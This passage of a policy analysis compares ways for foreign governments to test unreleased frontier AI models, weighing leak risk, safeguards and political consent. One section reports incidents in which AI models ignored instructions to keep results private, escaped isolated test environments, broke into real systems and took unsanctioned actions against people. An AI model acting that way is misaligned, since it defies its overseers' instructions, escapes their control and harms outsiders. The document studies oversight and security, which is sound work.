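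The group reportedly used Mythos only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg's source said the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and there was no sign at the time that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. Neither account mentions stolen weights.

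The single-source claim in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos is weaker evidence. Officials reportedly feared that the group would distil the model, but Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company, as Hoefer notes.

Anthropic also leaked information through its own mistakes. In March it revealed the existence of Mythos Preview too early through a misconfigured website system, and later that month it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

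AI models can leak information too. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, escaped onto the internet and posted them on a public site, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The models that broke into Hugging Face that month also escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, while running without their usual safeguards.

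Foreign institutes also run tests of this kind. Even when a model runs on the developer's servers, the simulated network it attacks may be on the institute's machines, so an error there could give an agent a route to the internet. AISI has disclosed both a configuration mistake in a cyber test and unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations. It did not report a leak of secrets in either case, but a similar failure could cause one.

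None of the leaks above came from a foreign safety institute, but that is only weak evidence that the institutes keep secrets well. An institute with a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year would go three years without one 94 per cent of the time, and an institute with a 20 per cent chance would do so about half the time. Some leaks may also never become public, because a competent spy tries to leave no trace and a government that found a leak might keep quiet to protect its access to the models.

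### A simple model

Nobody has enough data to measure how often a safety institute leaks, but a simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of sites. Let *p* be the chance that one site leaks in a year, and *n* the number of sites. Each site avoids a leak with probability 1 − *p*. If the sites are independent, they all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

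With an illustrative *p* of 2 per cent:

| Sites | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

The results depend heavily on *p*. For ten sites, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5 per cent if *p* is 0.5 per cent, and 40 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting leaks.

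The same calculation works for people. David Lindner, a security officer at the company Contrast Security, said the Mythos leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the login in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people would be 63 per cent.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Sites differ in security. Suppose nine institutes each have a 1 per cent chance of a leak and the tenth has an 11 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak is 18.7 per cent, almost the same as before. Leaving out the weak institute reduces that chance to 8.6 per cent. An attacker who can tell which institute is weakest will target it first, so the true figure with all ten is probably higher.

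Leaks at different sites can have a common cause, as the theft from Mercor suggests. Several safety institutes use Inspect, so a flaw in that software could expose them all. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of a leak of its own, plus a 1 per cent chance of a shared failure that hits every site. Each site's total risk is still about 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak among the ten falls to 10.5 per cent, while the chance that all ten leak in the same year rises from almost nothing to about 1 per cent. This correlation reduces the expected harm if the sites all hold the same logs, because a second leaked copy adds little to the harm of the first, but if they hold different secrets, a shared failure would release all of them.

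A single shared site may hold more material and attract more attackers. If ten institutes each hold a copy of the same logs, replacing them with one site reduces the chance of a leak unless that site is more than nine times as likely to leak as each institute was. If each institute instead holds a different tenth of the material, the ten lose an average of 2 per cent of the total each year (10 × 2% × one tenth). A single site with a 2 per cent chance of losing everything has the same average loss, so it is the worse choice if it attracts even slightly more interest from attackers.

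Finally, *n* has to include every place that holds the raw results. If one institute tests a model and sends the full logs to nine others, there are ten sites to attack and the risk is back to 18.3 per cent. That kind of pooling saves the developer work but does almost nothing to prevent leaks.

### Comparing the four designs

For weights, the four designs are equal as long as the file stays on the developer's servers, because none of them creates another copy to steal. For the full logs of a test, they differ a good deal. With ten governments and a *p* of 2 per cent at every site outside the company:

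| Design | Where the full logs are | Yearly chance of a leak outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Ten institutes, each with its own tests | 18.3% |
| Pooled testing, full logs for everyone | Ten institutes | 18.3% |
| Pooled testing, two institutes for each of four risk areas | Eight institutes, each with about a quarter | 14.9%, or 4.0% for any one area |
| Pooled testing, full logs for two members | Two institutes | 4.0% |
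| Pooled testing, scores only for the others | One institute | 2.0% |
| Rotating inspectors | The developer only | None for the logs, 2.0% for notes at the joint office |
| Treaty-based agency | Its headquarters | 2.0% |

The bilateral figure assumes ten separate agreements. If only Britain has one, it falls to 2 per cent, though nine governments then learn nothing.

The ranking depends most on who receives the full logs, because this determines whether pooled testing is among the safest designs or level with the worst. An agency's rank depends on how much the test results overlap. It is clearly safer than ten bilateral agreements if the ten institutes would otherwise run much the same tests. If they would run different ones, the agency concentrates material that would otherwise be spread out, and it would also keep many developers' results for years.

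Rotating inspectors are the people most likely to learn how a company trains its models and what it plans to sell, and they take that knowledge home. The table leaves out this risk because it counts only logs, which is why it shows them as the safest option. Suppose again that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year. If inspectors always return to the same company, nine of them know its secrets and the chance of a leak is 0.9 per cent. If they move between companies until all 45 have worked at each one, it is 4.4 per cent. Both figures grow as inspectors leave the roster and are replaced, because former inspectors still know what they saw. A developer most worried about revealing its training methods should therefore prefer ten institutes sending queries, while one more worried about working jailbreaks might prefer the inspectors.

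Foreign sites add to the risk of a leak even if developers are already easy to rob. If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of leaking its own copy of the logs, adding one foreign site raises the total risk to 11.8 per cent, and adding ten raises it to 26.5 per cent. Developers' weak security is therefore a better reason to discount the risk from a few extra sites than from many.

Assuming that every foreign site is equally risky may also be unfair to some governments. AISI has staff from the intelligence agencies and the backing of a state with classified buildings and networks, so it could well be harder to steal from than the companies it tests. The same is probably not true of a new institute that borrows researchers from five universities.

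### Safeguards and their limits

Testing on the developer's own systems protects the weights and should be the default. The developer can also record every query, limit their number and cancel a login if it is used strangely. But it can read the institute's test questions unless the contract prevents this, and the answers are still stored on the institute's computers.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed area of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. The developer supplies the weights, the institute supplies its questions, and the chip proves which program it is running before either side releases a key. This protection has physical limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal AI secrets, including direct attacks on secure hardware and side-channel attacks, which can work out what a chip is doing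 from signals such as its radio emissions. An enclave also can't protect the results once they leave it.

In a clean room, testers study sensitive material in a closed space or computer system and take out only what both sides approve. Radio shielding, exit searches and bans on outside devices can make copying files very hard, but they can't stop people from remembering what they saw. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI, including the attention mechanism behind today's language models, were compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

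Those experts considered human spying the greatest threat, including bribery, blackmail, planted employees and friendly questions at a conference. Vetting can find debts and undisclosed foreign contacts, but it is much worse at finding people who talk too much. Requiring two people to open the most sensitive material together helps, particularly if they come from different countries and neither can copy anything without the other seeing. It also takes twice as many staff, which few institutes can spare.

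Splitting knowledge between teams limits what any one person can give away. At RAND's second level, this is an informal habit of telling people only what they need to know. At the third, organisations set up formal compartments with lists of who may access them. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret ones. A pooled test could apply this by keeping the cyber team's logs from the biology team. But researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields, which this separation would make harder.

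Sharing only conclusions is the simplest way to reduce *n*, but a conclusion can reveal a dangerous capability. Where members need the full logs, the tester could vary the wording slightly in each member's copy, without altering any figures, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the member that received it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include similar traps at their fourth level. The prospect of being caught may make an institute more careful, but the tester can trace a leak only after it has happened.

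Waiting to share a finding has few drawbacks and can greatly reduce the risk of a harmful leak. Suppose ten institutes need the text of a jailbreak, and the developer needs 30 days to block it. If all ten have it from the first day, the chance that at least one leaks it while it still works is about 1.6 per cent, assuming each institute's 2 per cent yearly risk of a leak is spread evenly over the year. If the nine that did not find it wait until the fix is ready, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. Waiting doesn't work for knowledge of a dangerous capability, which no fix can make harmless, or for governments that need to prepare their defences before the release.

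Protecting against state attackers is expensive. The measures at RAND's top two levels slow down research, restrict where people may travel and work, and can take years to build. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that radio shielding and soundproof rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential. Ten governments would each have to pay for such measures, whereas an agency would pay once. A single site has this advantage, which could outweigh the extra attention it attracts.

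### If a rival state is a member

The formula assumes that members try to keep secrets. The designer should treat *p* as 100 per cent for a rival state that receives raw results, since its government is the one the others are trying to keep the secret from. If China and nine American allies received the same logs, the chance of a leak to China would be 100 per cent, however good the allies' security was. If China received only the conclusions, the remaining risk would be 16.6 per cent, from the nine allies.

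The harm from a leak then depends on how much the rival would gain beyond what it can already get. Ordinary queries to released models may add little. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, OpenAI and Google have legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists the parent companies as linked to China's military. OpenAI later suspended users connected to Alibaba because it suspected distillation. A Chinese tester with a few thousand supervised queries would probably learn less than one of those subsidiaries could as a customer.

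Deeper access to a version with reduced safeguards would show a rival's cyber forces what the next generation of attacks could look like, months before the model's release. Training methods would be worth more to China than to almost any other member, because it has the chips and engineers to use them. A rival's membership would therefore do the most damage under the rotating inspector design. Even if the rival's inspectors followed every rule, their government could question them when they came home, much as American intelligence gained access through the UN inspections in Iraq.

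An agency could limit leaks better by giving its members different levels of access. All members would receive the conclusions on the same day, but only staff from states without a competing developer would read full logs or work with reduced safeguards. The same rule would have to keep American staff from reading the logs of Chinese models. A rival could fairly object that it would be trusting conclusions it couldn't check. The agency could partly address this objection by letting the rival write some of the test questions and see the scores on them, which would reveal little about how the model works.

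An excluded rival still adds to the risk because it can try to rob or bribe any of the members. The *p* of 2 per cent for each ally already includes that possibility.

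## Who would agree to each design

Adding a rival state to an agency increases the risk of leaks. It also makes agreement harder, because every extra party can refuse to join or ask for something in return. Some refusals matter far more than others. The US president, for example, can block all four designs.

### Counting the consents

Take one American developer and nine partner governments, the number of foreign members in the Network:

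| Design | Developer | US executive | Congress | Partner governments | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement with one government | 1 | 1 (must not object) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pooled testing | 1 | 1 (must not object) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Rotating inspectors | 1 | 1 (must approve people and visas) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Treaty-based agency without China | 0 | 1 (must sign) | 1 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
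| Treaty-based agency with China | 0 | 1 (must sign) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

Developers would not need to sign a treaty, because American law would require them to give access, but they would certainly lobby Congress over that law. Congress counts as one consent in the table but is really several. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. The law giving the agency access needs a majority in both houses. Most partner governments would also need their parliaments' approval, which could raise the number of consents for an agency without China from 11 to 20.

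If each consent had a 90 per cent chance of being given, a design that needed three would have a 73 per cent chance of success, one that needed 11 would have a 31 per cent chance, and one that needed 20 would have a 12 per cent chance. In practice, the chances vary much more. Nine partners that each have a 99 per cent chance of agreeing will all agree 91 per cent of the time. If the president has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the design has at most a 10 per cent chance of success, however few other consents it needs.

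### The United States

The US government already gets something it wants from pooled testing, because CAISI can influence how the Network's nine other members test AI without giving any of them access to an unreleased American model. NIST writes that CAISI founded the Network and that the members' early consensus on test methods reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. CAISI says it takes part to promote American values and interests.

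President Trump has repeatedly rejected international AI rules. In September 2026 he called a global regulatory framework a "globalist scheme" (reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of "superintelligence", his preferred word for AI, and would not let it happen. He admitted in the same speech that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

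His administration has accepted some controls at home. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) says this suggests his opposition to binding requirements might be shifting. He seems to object most to foreign control over American companies. He would probably see a treaty agency as foreign control even if it could only test models, not block them.

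The official who defended the September request said the White House wanted to review new models and protect American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This reason is narrower than a general objection to foreign oversight. Partners can meet that concern by giving US agencies a fixed head start of a few days, but they have no similar answer to the general objection.

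### Britain

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards", as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported. Burnham said the standards should give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

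Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told MPs he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: human control, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risks, and public benefit. Independent assessment comes closest to giving foreign governments access to models, but the summary doesn't specify whether the assessors would work for governments. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, so it is asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet imposed at home.

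Bilateral access gives Britain's AISI a standing that no other foreign institute has. A compact that gave everyone the same access would end that, but Britain would no longer depend on one ally's goodwill. Burnham's government did not sign the call for international oversight that 20 other states made in September. It may have wanted to stay acceptable to Washington as a broker, though it has not said so.

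The plan was still vague in early December. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico article, describes two stages. The first is technical standards that AI companies would largely police themselves, and the second is a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. An unnamed Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. One MP's complaint is weak evidence, but another source said that Burnham's team was still working on the four safeguards the weekend before he presented them.

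### The European Commission and other governments without a leading developer

The Commission has objected to unequal treatment since the June export order. On 14 June it said measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). On 17 June Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives that safe use of the best models was in both sides' interest (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

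On that principle, the Commission should dislike separate deals. The October reversal reportedly restored Britain's privilege but did nothing for the other partners. The Commission would do better under pooled testing or a treaty, if it could join without giving up its enforcement powers.

Virkkunen also said the June episode showed that Europe needs technological sovereignty. RUSI describes a Commission package to support European-grown AI tools, and a plan by British companies, including BAE Systems, to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects bring real independence. If one of them reached the frontier, its government could offer the United States access to it in exchange for access to American models, which no foreign government can do with a closed model today.

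Middle powers made their most explicit demand on 21 September in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders and ministers from 20 states and by von der Leyen. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". The text is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

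The Network is far from a common position. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed, but France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States did not. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that China and India also stayed out.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the call because AI risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Most of the signatories would benefit more from reliable test results than from direct access to the models. Moldova and Iceland, for example, are unlikely to build teams that can test a frontier model, and the call includes a request for "trusted evaluation" in all regions. These governments have little to lose from any design that includes them, which makes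 their signatures easy to get but also means that they put little pressure on Washington. The EU members are a partial exception, because American companies need their market.

### China

At their September summit, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side. The main difference is that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Neither excerpt offers either side access to the other's models.

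The US and China have since come slightly closer to discussing testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, while having "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal on "minimum guardrails", but the other accounts of the summit do not confirm it.

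In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit a few months later. The proposal emphasised common rules and help for developing countries, but did not offer foreigners a right to examine unreleased Chinese models.

China would gain equal status from a treaty agency, and perhaps some access to American models. It would have to admit inspectors in return, and would probably ask for something more, most likely looser US controls on chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries protested, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). To get China to sign, Washington would then have to accept foreign oversight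 and fewer chip controls, both of which it dislikes.

### The developers

NDTV Profit reported that several technology executives have called for a coordinated global approach to AI, which Trump rejected. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development. Its proposed principles for legislation include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation.

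The same companies do what the host state asks. Anthropic obeyed the June order and appears to have followed the September request. According to RUSI, companies have a commercial reason to comply, because being an early partner of the US government helps them win contracts and keep competitors out. Without a common standard, each company also negotiates alone, and one already in a dispute with Washington can hardly refuse.

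The executives may still be sincere. A company that shares a model with foreigners against the government's wishes faces the consequences alone, whereas a treaty would put the same duty on its competitors. RUSI similarly argues that a shared standard would help companies resist the pressure, though it would not remove it. Still, an executive risks very little by calling for a treaty while the president is certain to refuse one. A promise to go to court would be better evidence of sincerity. In 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. No frontier developer is publicly known to have promised the same for a safety institute's access.

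Developers have most to gain from pooled testing, if one test replaces several, and most to fear from inspectors inside the building.

These positions suggest the following answers, most of which are inferences because few of the parties have seen a concrete proposal:

| Party | Bilateral agreements | Pooled testing of unreleased models | Rotating inspectors | Treaty-based agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
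| US president | Yes for Britain, case by case for others | Possibly, with close allies | Very probably no | No |
| Developers | Yes, with a few institutes | Probably, if it reduces the number of tests | Only with tight limits on what leaves the building | Perhaps, if it binds competitors |
| Britain | Yes | Yes, especially if AISI leads | Probably | Yes, unless it costs AISI its present access |
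| European Commission | Yes, on equal terms | Yes, if it can still enforce its law | Probably | Yes |
| Other middle powers | Yes, but developers make few offers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only as an equal of the United States |

### Is only bilateral access realistic?

People who think bilateral agreements are easier to reach can point to October, when Britain lobbied against Washington's request that companies hold their models back. The administration reportedly dropped the request within 17 days of its becoming public. No parliament voted, and no other government had to agree. The 20 states that signed the September call got no access from it.

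Lobbying probably helped in the October case, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much. The models named in the request had been on sale since 22 September, so US agencies may simply have finished their review. The administration was also becoming stricter with developers at the time, as the task force's announcement on incidents shows.

Few other governments could repeat what Britain did. Britain had the best-funded institute in the world, years of work with the developers and a king who could bring ministers and American executives together. It was also asking to regain access it had recently had, which is a different request from asking for access for the first time.

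Pooled testing among a few allies looks realistic, so bilateral access is not the only design that can work. Ten members of the Network, including the United States, have agreed on test methods, and in 2024 the British and American institutes tested two unreleased models side by side. Adding a third institute to such a test would need one more government's consent and no new law.

The events of October also show that the president's speeches are a poor guide to what his officials will allow. Other governments can get a lot from his administration if they don't describe their requests as regulation. He dismissed a global framework in September, and less than three weeks later his administration reportedly cleared the way for British testers. He rejected global regulation again on 19 November, with no reported effect on AISI's access.

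### Can a shared danger produce a treaty quickly?

Dangerous incidents have influenced governments in 2026. The September call cited AI systems that had escaped their tests and broken into real systems. In late November hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said they used AI tools. One of Politico's sources said the attack convinced him that the matter had become serious. In the same week Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation to test new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

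The host state's security worries in June and September instead led it to restrict foreign access. A frightened government that holds the technology may share less of it, so a shock would not necessarily help foreign testers.

Support for foreign access after an AI incident would depend largely on who seemed to be at fault. If an American developer's agents shut down hospitals in several allied countries and nobody outside the company could find out why, those countries would demand access and many Americans would sympathise. If instead a foreign group caused the damage with a login stolen from a safety institute, Congress would be more likely to ban foreign testing than to guarantee it.

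Earlier shocks did produce fast treaties, but these avoided inspections. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which took effect that October. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to tell others about such accidents but does not give anyone the right to enter the plant.

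The American-Chinese incident channel of September 2026 fits that pattern. A treaty on reporting incidents could plausibly follow within a year of an AI disaster. A right to test unreleased models is closer to the inspections that negotiators gave up on in 1963.

### A small club, and whether to leave out China

An unnamed official told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing". A small coalition should be easier to negotiate than an agreement in the G20, which has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, and decides by consensus, so any member can weaken the text. A coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia would need only four governments to agree. They already share intelligence with each other and with New Zealand, which should help them agree on vetting and secrecy.

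Shrinking the group removes the governments most willing to agree and keeps the least willing one. A smaller group helps only if the president objects to the number of partners or to particular ones, which he might, since every extra institute adds some risk of a leak. Limiting the group to English-speaking allies would also anger the Commission, which could respond by using its legal powers more aggressively to demand access.

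If the purpose is to test frontier models, a club without China could still learn a lot about both American and Chinese ones. It would not need China's consent to test American models, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. AISI and CAISI tested one of these, Kimi K3, without needing an access agreement with Beijing. However, the club would see most Chinese models only after release, and it would lose that access if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

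China's absence would be a much more serious problem for an agreement that slows or limits AI development, because American companies would reasonably refuse to wait while Chinese competitors carried on. The same objection applies, less strongly, to any test that delays a release.

Separate arrangements look more practical than a single body. The United States could give allies access to its models while exchanging only test methods and incident reports with China, as Bessent said he expected. The two countries could then each run the agreed tests on their own models. Neither would have much reason to believe the other's scores, but both would understand what the scores meant.

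### What could be agreed, and when

The following chances are rough judgements made in early December 2026. The five-year column includes the possibility of a shock.

| Arrangement | By December 2027 | By December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A second foreign government publicly confirms that it tests closed American models before any release | 45% | 85% |
| At least three governments jointly test an unreleased American model | 20% | 55% |
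| The United States promises at least one ally, in writing, notice before access ends | 15% | 40% |
| Government inspectors from several countries work inside an American developer | 3% | 15% |
| A treaty agency has a legal right to test American models | Under 1% | 3% |

More bilateral agreements are the most likely result within one year. The G20 may well sign a Manchester compact, but because the United States and China are both involved, it will probably contain principles and incident reporting but no right of access. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, expects even full technical standards to take years. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

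Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, told Politico that officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at their first meetings, in December or January, and in March. If the March draft does not mention access for government testers, the final compact probably won't either.

The main change within five years will be a new US president. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which leaves his successor almost three years before December 2031. A more willing president could approve joint tests and written promises of notice in months, because neither needs Congress. A treaty agency would take longer. If the new president proposed one in January 2029 and it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, it would open in September 2032, after the five-year period ends.

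A host state will probably accept inspectors from several governments, or an agency with a legal right to test, only after a shock that damages it as well as its allies. Governments that want access to be part of the response should draft an agreement beforehand. Governments agreed on the Chernobyl convention quickly partly because experts at the IAEA had written guidelines on reporting accidents the year before.

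## Choosing a design and combining several

A government that wants a draft agreement ready before the next shock has to choose a design first. It should start by deciding what it wants to learn, because some purposes need no foreign access.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Fix the purpose. A government that wants to warn its power companies about new cyberattacks needs different information from one that wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards work in its own language. If it has several purposes, it should go through the steps separately for each.
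2. Take the shallowest access that serves the purpose.
3. Name everyone who can stop the access and how fast they can do it. The list should include officials who can make an informal request and the developer's staff who can cancel a login.
4. Estimate the leak. Count the places and people that will hold raw results, and ask what a thief could do with them.
5. Count the consents, and find the party least likely to agree.
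6. Plan for losing access. Decide before the first test what the institute will still have the morning after a cutoff and what its staff will do that week.

If a leak looks too harmful or one of the required consents looks impossible to get, the designer should go back to the second step and consider shallower access, which usually reduces the risk and removes some of the objections. If no shallower access would serve the purpose, the government has to change the purpose or wait.

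| Purpose | Shallowest access that serves it | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Check safeguards in the national language | Queries to the released model | An ordinary customer account |
| Warn companies and agencies about new attacks | Another institute's results, from tests with safeguards reduced | Pooled testing |
| Help a developer repair flaws before release | Queries to the unreleased model, with and without safeguards | A bilateral agreement |
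| Learn how accidents happen during development | Logs, internal records and talks with staff | Inspectors |
| Confirm that a rival is keeping a promise to limit development | Data centres and training records | A treaty-based agency |

Many governments will find they need less access than they first meant to ask for. Help Net Security reported that when AISI published its December tests of two OpenAI models, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Any other government could have given its companies the same advice that day without testing anything. But it would have had to wait for AISI to publish, which for GPT-6 Astra took about three months from the model's release.

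### The four designs side by side

| Design | Host-state withdrawal | Leak exposure | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Weak: the host state has promised nothing, though staff and records remain | Low for one institute, high for ten that each keep logs | Best: three consents and no new law |
| Pooled testing | A little better: several governments keep the results | Low if one or two members hold the full logs, high if all do | Fair among a few close allies, poor for unreleased models across the whole Network |
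| Rotating inspectors | Mixed: expulsions attract attention, but refusing visas is enough | Few files leave, but inspectors remember training methods | Poor: the US president and the developers would both resist |
| Treaty-based agency | Best on paper: long notice and a duty in national law | One site to guard, holding years of results | Very poor: needs the president and Congress |

The host state is least likely to accept the two designs that would make withdrawal most awkward. A government that holds out for either will have no access in the meantime.

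Bilateral agreements and pooled testing work well together. A pool needs at least one member with a login to an unreleased model, which currently requires an agreement with the developer. Having a second institute hold the full logs makes a leak somewhat more likely, but members then don't have to rely on a single copy of the evidence if one login is cancelled.

### One close ally with a strong institute

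A government in Britain's position wants access mainly to help developers fix flaws before release. It should sign a binding contract with each leading developer and ask the host state for a written promise of notice.

This institute needs the version of the model that customers will get and one with reduced safeguards. It doesn't need the weights or the training methods, and saying so at the start will make agreement easier. The ally itself has to consent, and so do the developer and the US president, who can each stop the access. One site outside the company holds the logs. October's reversal suggests that the president's officials will accept this much from Britain.

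To prepare for a cutoff, the institute should favour tests that it can restart quickly. AISI's simulated company network is a good example. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 40 runs would cost about $6,700. With enough machines to run them side by side, the institute could probably finish within a few days. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, but a week of access would still have been enough.

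The recommendation holds only while interruptions to access stay short. AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, and the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks. If interruptions regularly lasted longer than seven weeks, early access would mostly produce findings about models that newer ones had already surpassed. The ally would then do better to join other governments in making access a condition of selling in their markets.

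### Ten middle powers with little testing capacity

These governments mostly want to know what upcoming models will be able to do, so they can protect hospitals, banks and power grids. They should pay a capable institute to run the tests, and provide it with prompts in their own languages and reviewers to grade the answers. All ten governments would receive the scores and main findings, and a second capable institute would hold the full logs and check a sample.

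If ten governments each contributed $2 million a year, they would raise $20 million, twice CAISI's budget and about a quarter of AISI's. Ten separate institutes with $2 million each could hardly compete for staff. Pooling would also put less at risk, because only two sites would hold the full logs.

Norway has taken a step in this direction. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, issued after a ministers' meeting on 12 November, the two governments say they will explore sharing testing practice between AISI and AI Norway and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement doesn't commit the UK to sharing test results for any particular model. A middle power should ask for that commitment and for proof that AISI's contracts with developers allow such sharing.

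Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has a more ambitious plan for a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. It would be based on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations but cannot compel its members to follow them. A board like that would need developers' agreement to get their models, so it would be pooled testing with ministers in charge. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported that on 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that anyone would set it up. Middle powers can start paying for tests before the board exists and hand the arrangement over to it later.

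This plan would fail if developers or Washington forbade AISI to share its results. The ten should then spend the same money on one joint institute of their own. It would start with released and open-weight models, and would at least be a stronger partner for developers than any of the ten alone. Finland and Estonia have already told other EU members that Europe needs an "independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

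### A group that includes the host state's main rival

If China joins, the group should share only test methods, incident reports and broad conclusions, and each country with frontier developers should test its own models. Nobody would hand over raw logs or logins to unreleased models.

The group could make each side's scores somewhat more believable to the other. The American and Chinese institutes could first run the agreed test on the same open-weight model and compare their logs, as the Network did in November 2024. That would show whether they run the test the same way. When a Chinese developer later published a model's weights, American testers could check the score the Chinese institute had reported before release. China would find it harder to check closed American models, so it might ask for a few supervised queries after each release.

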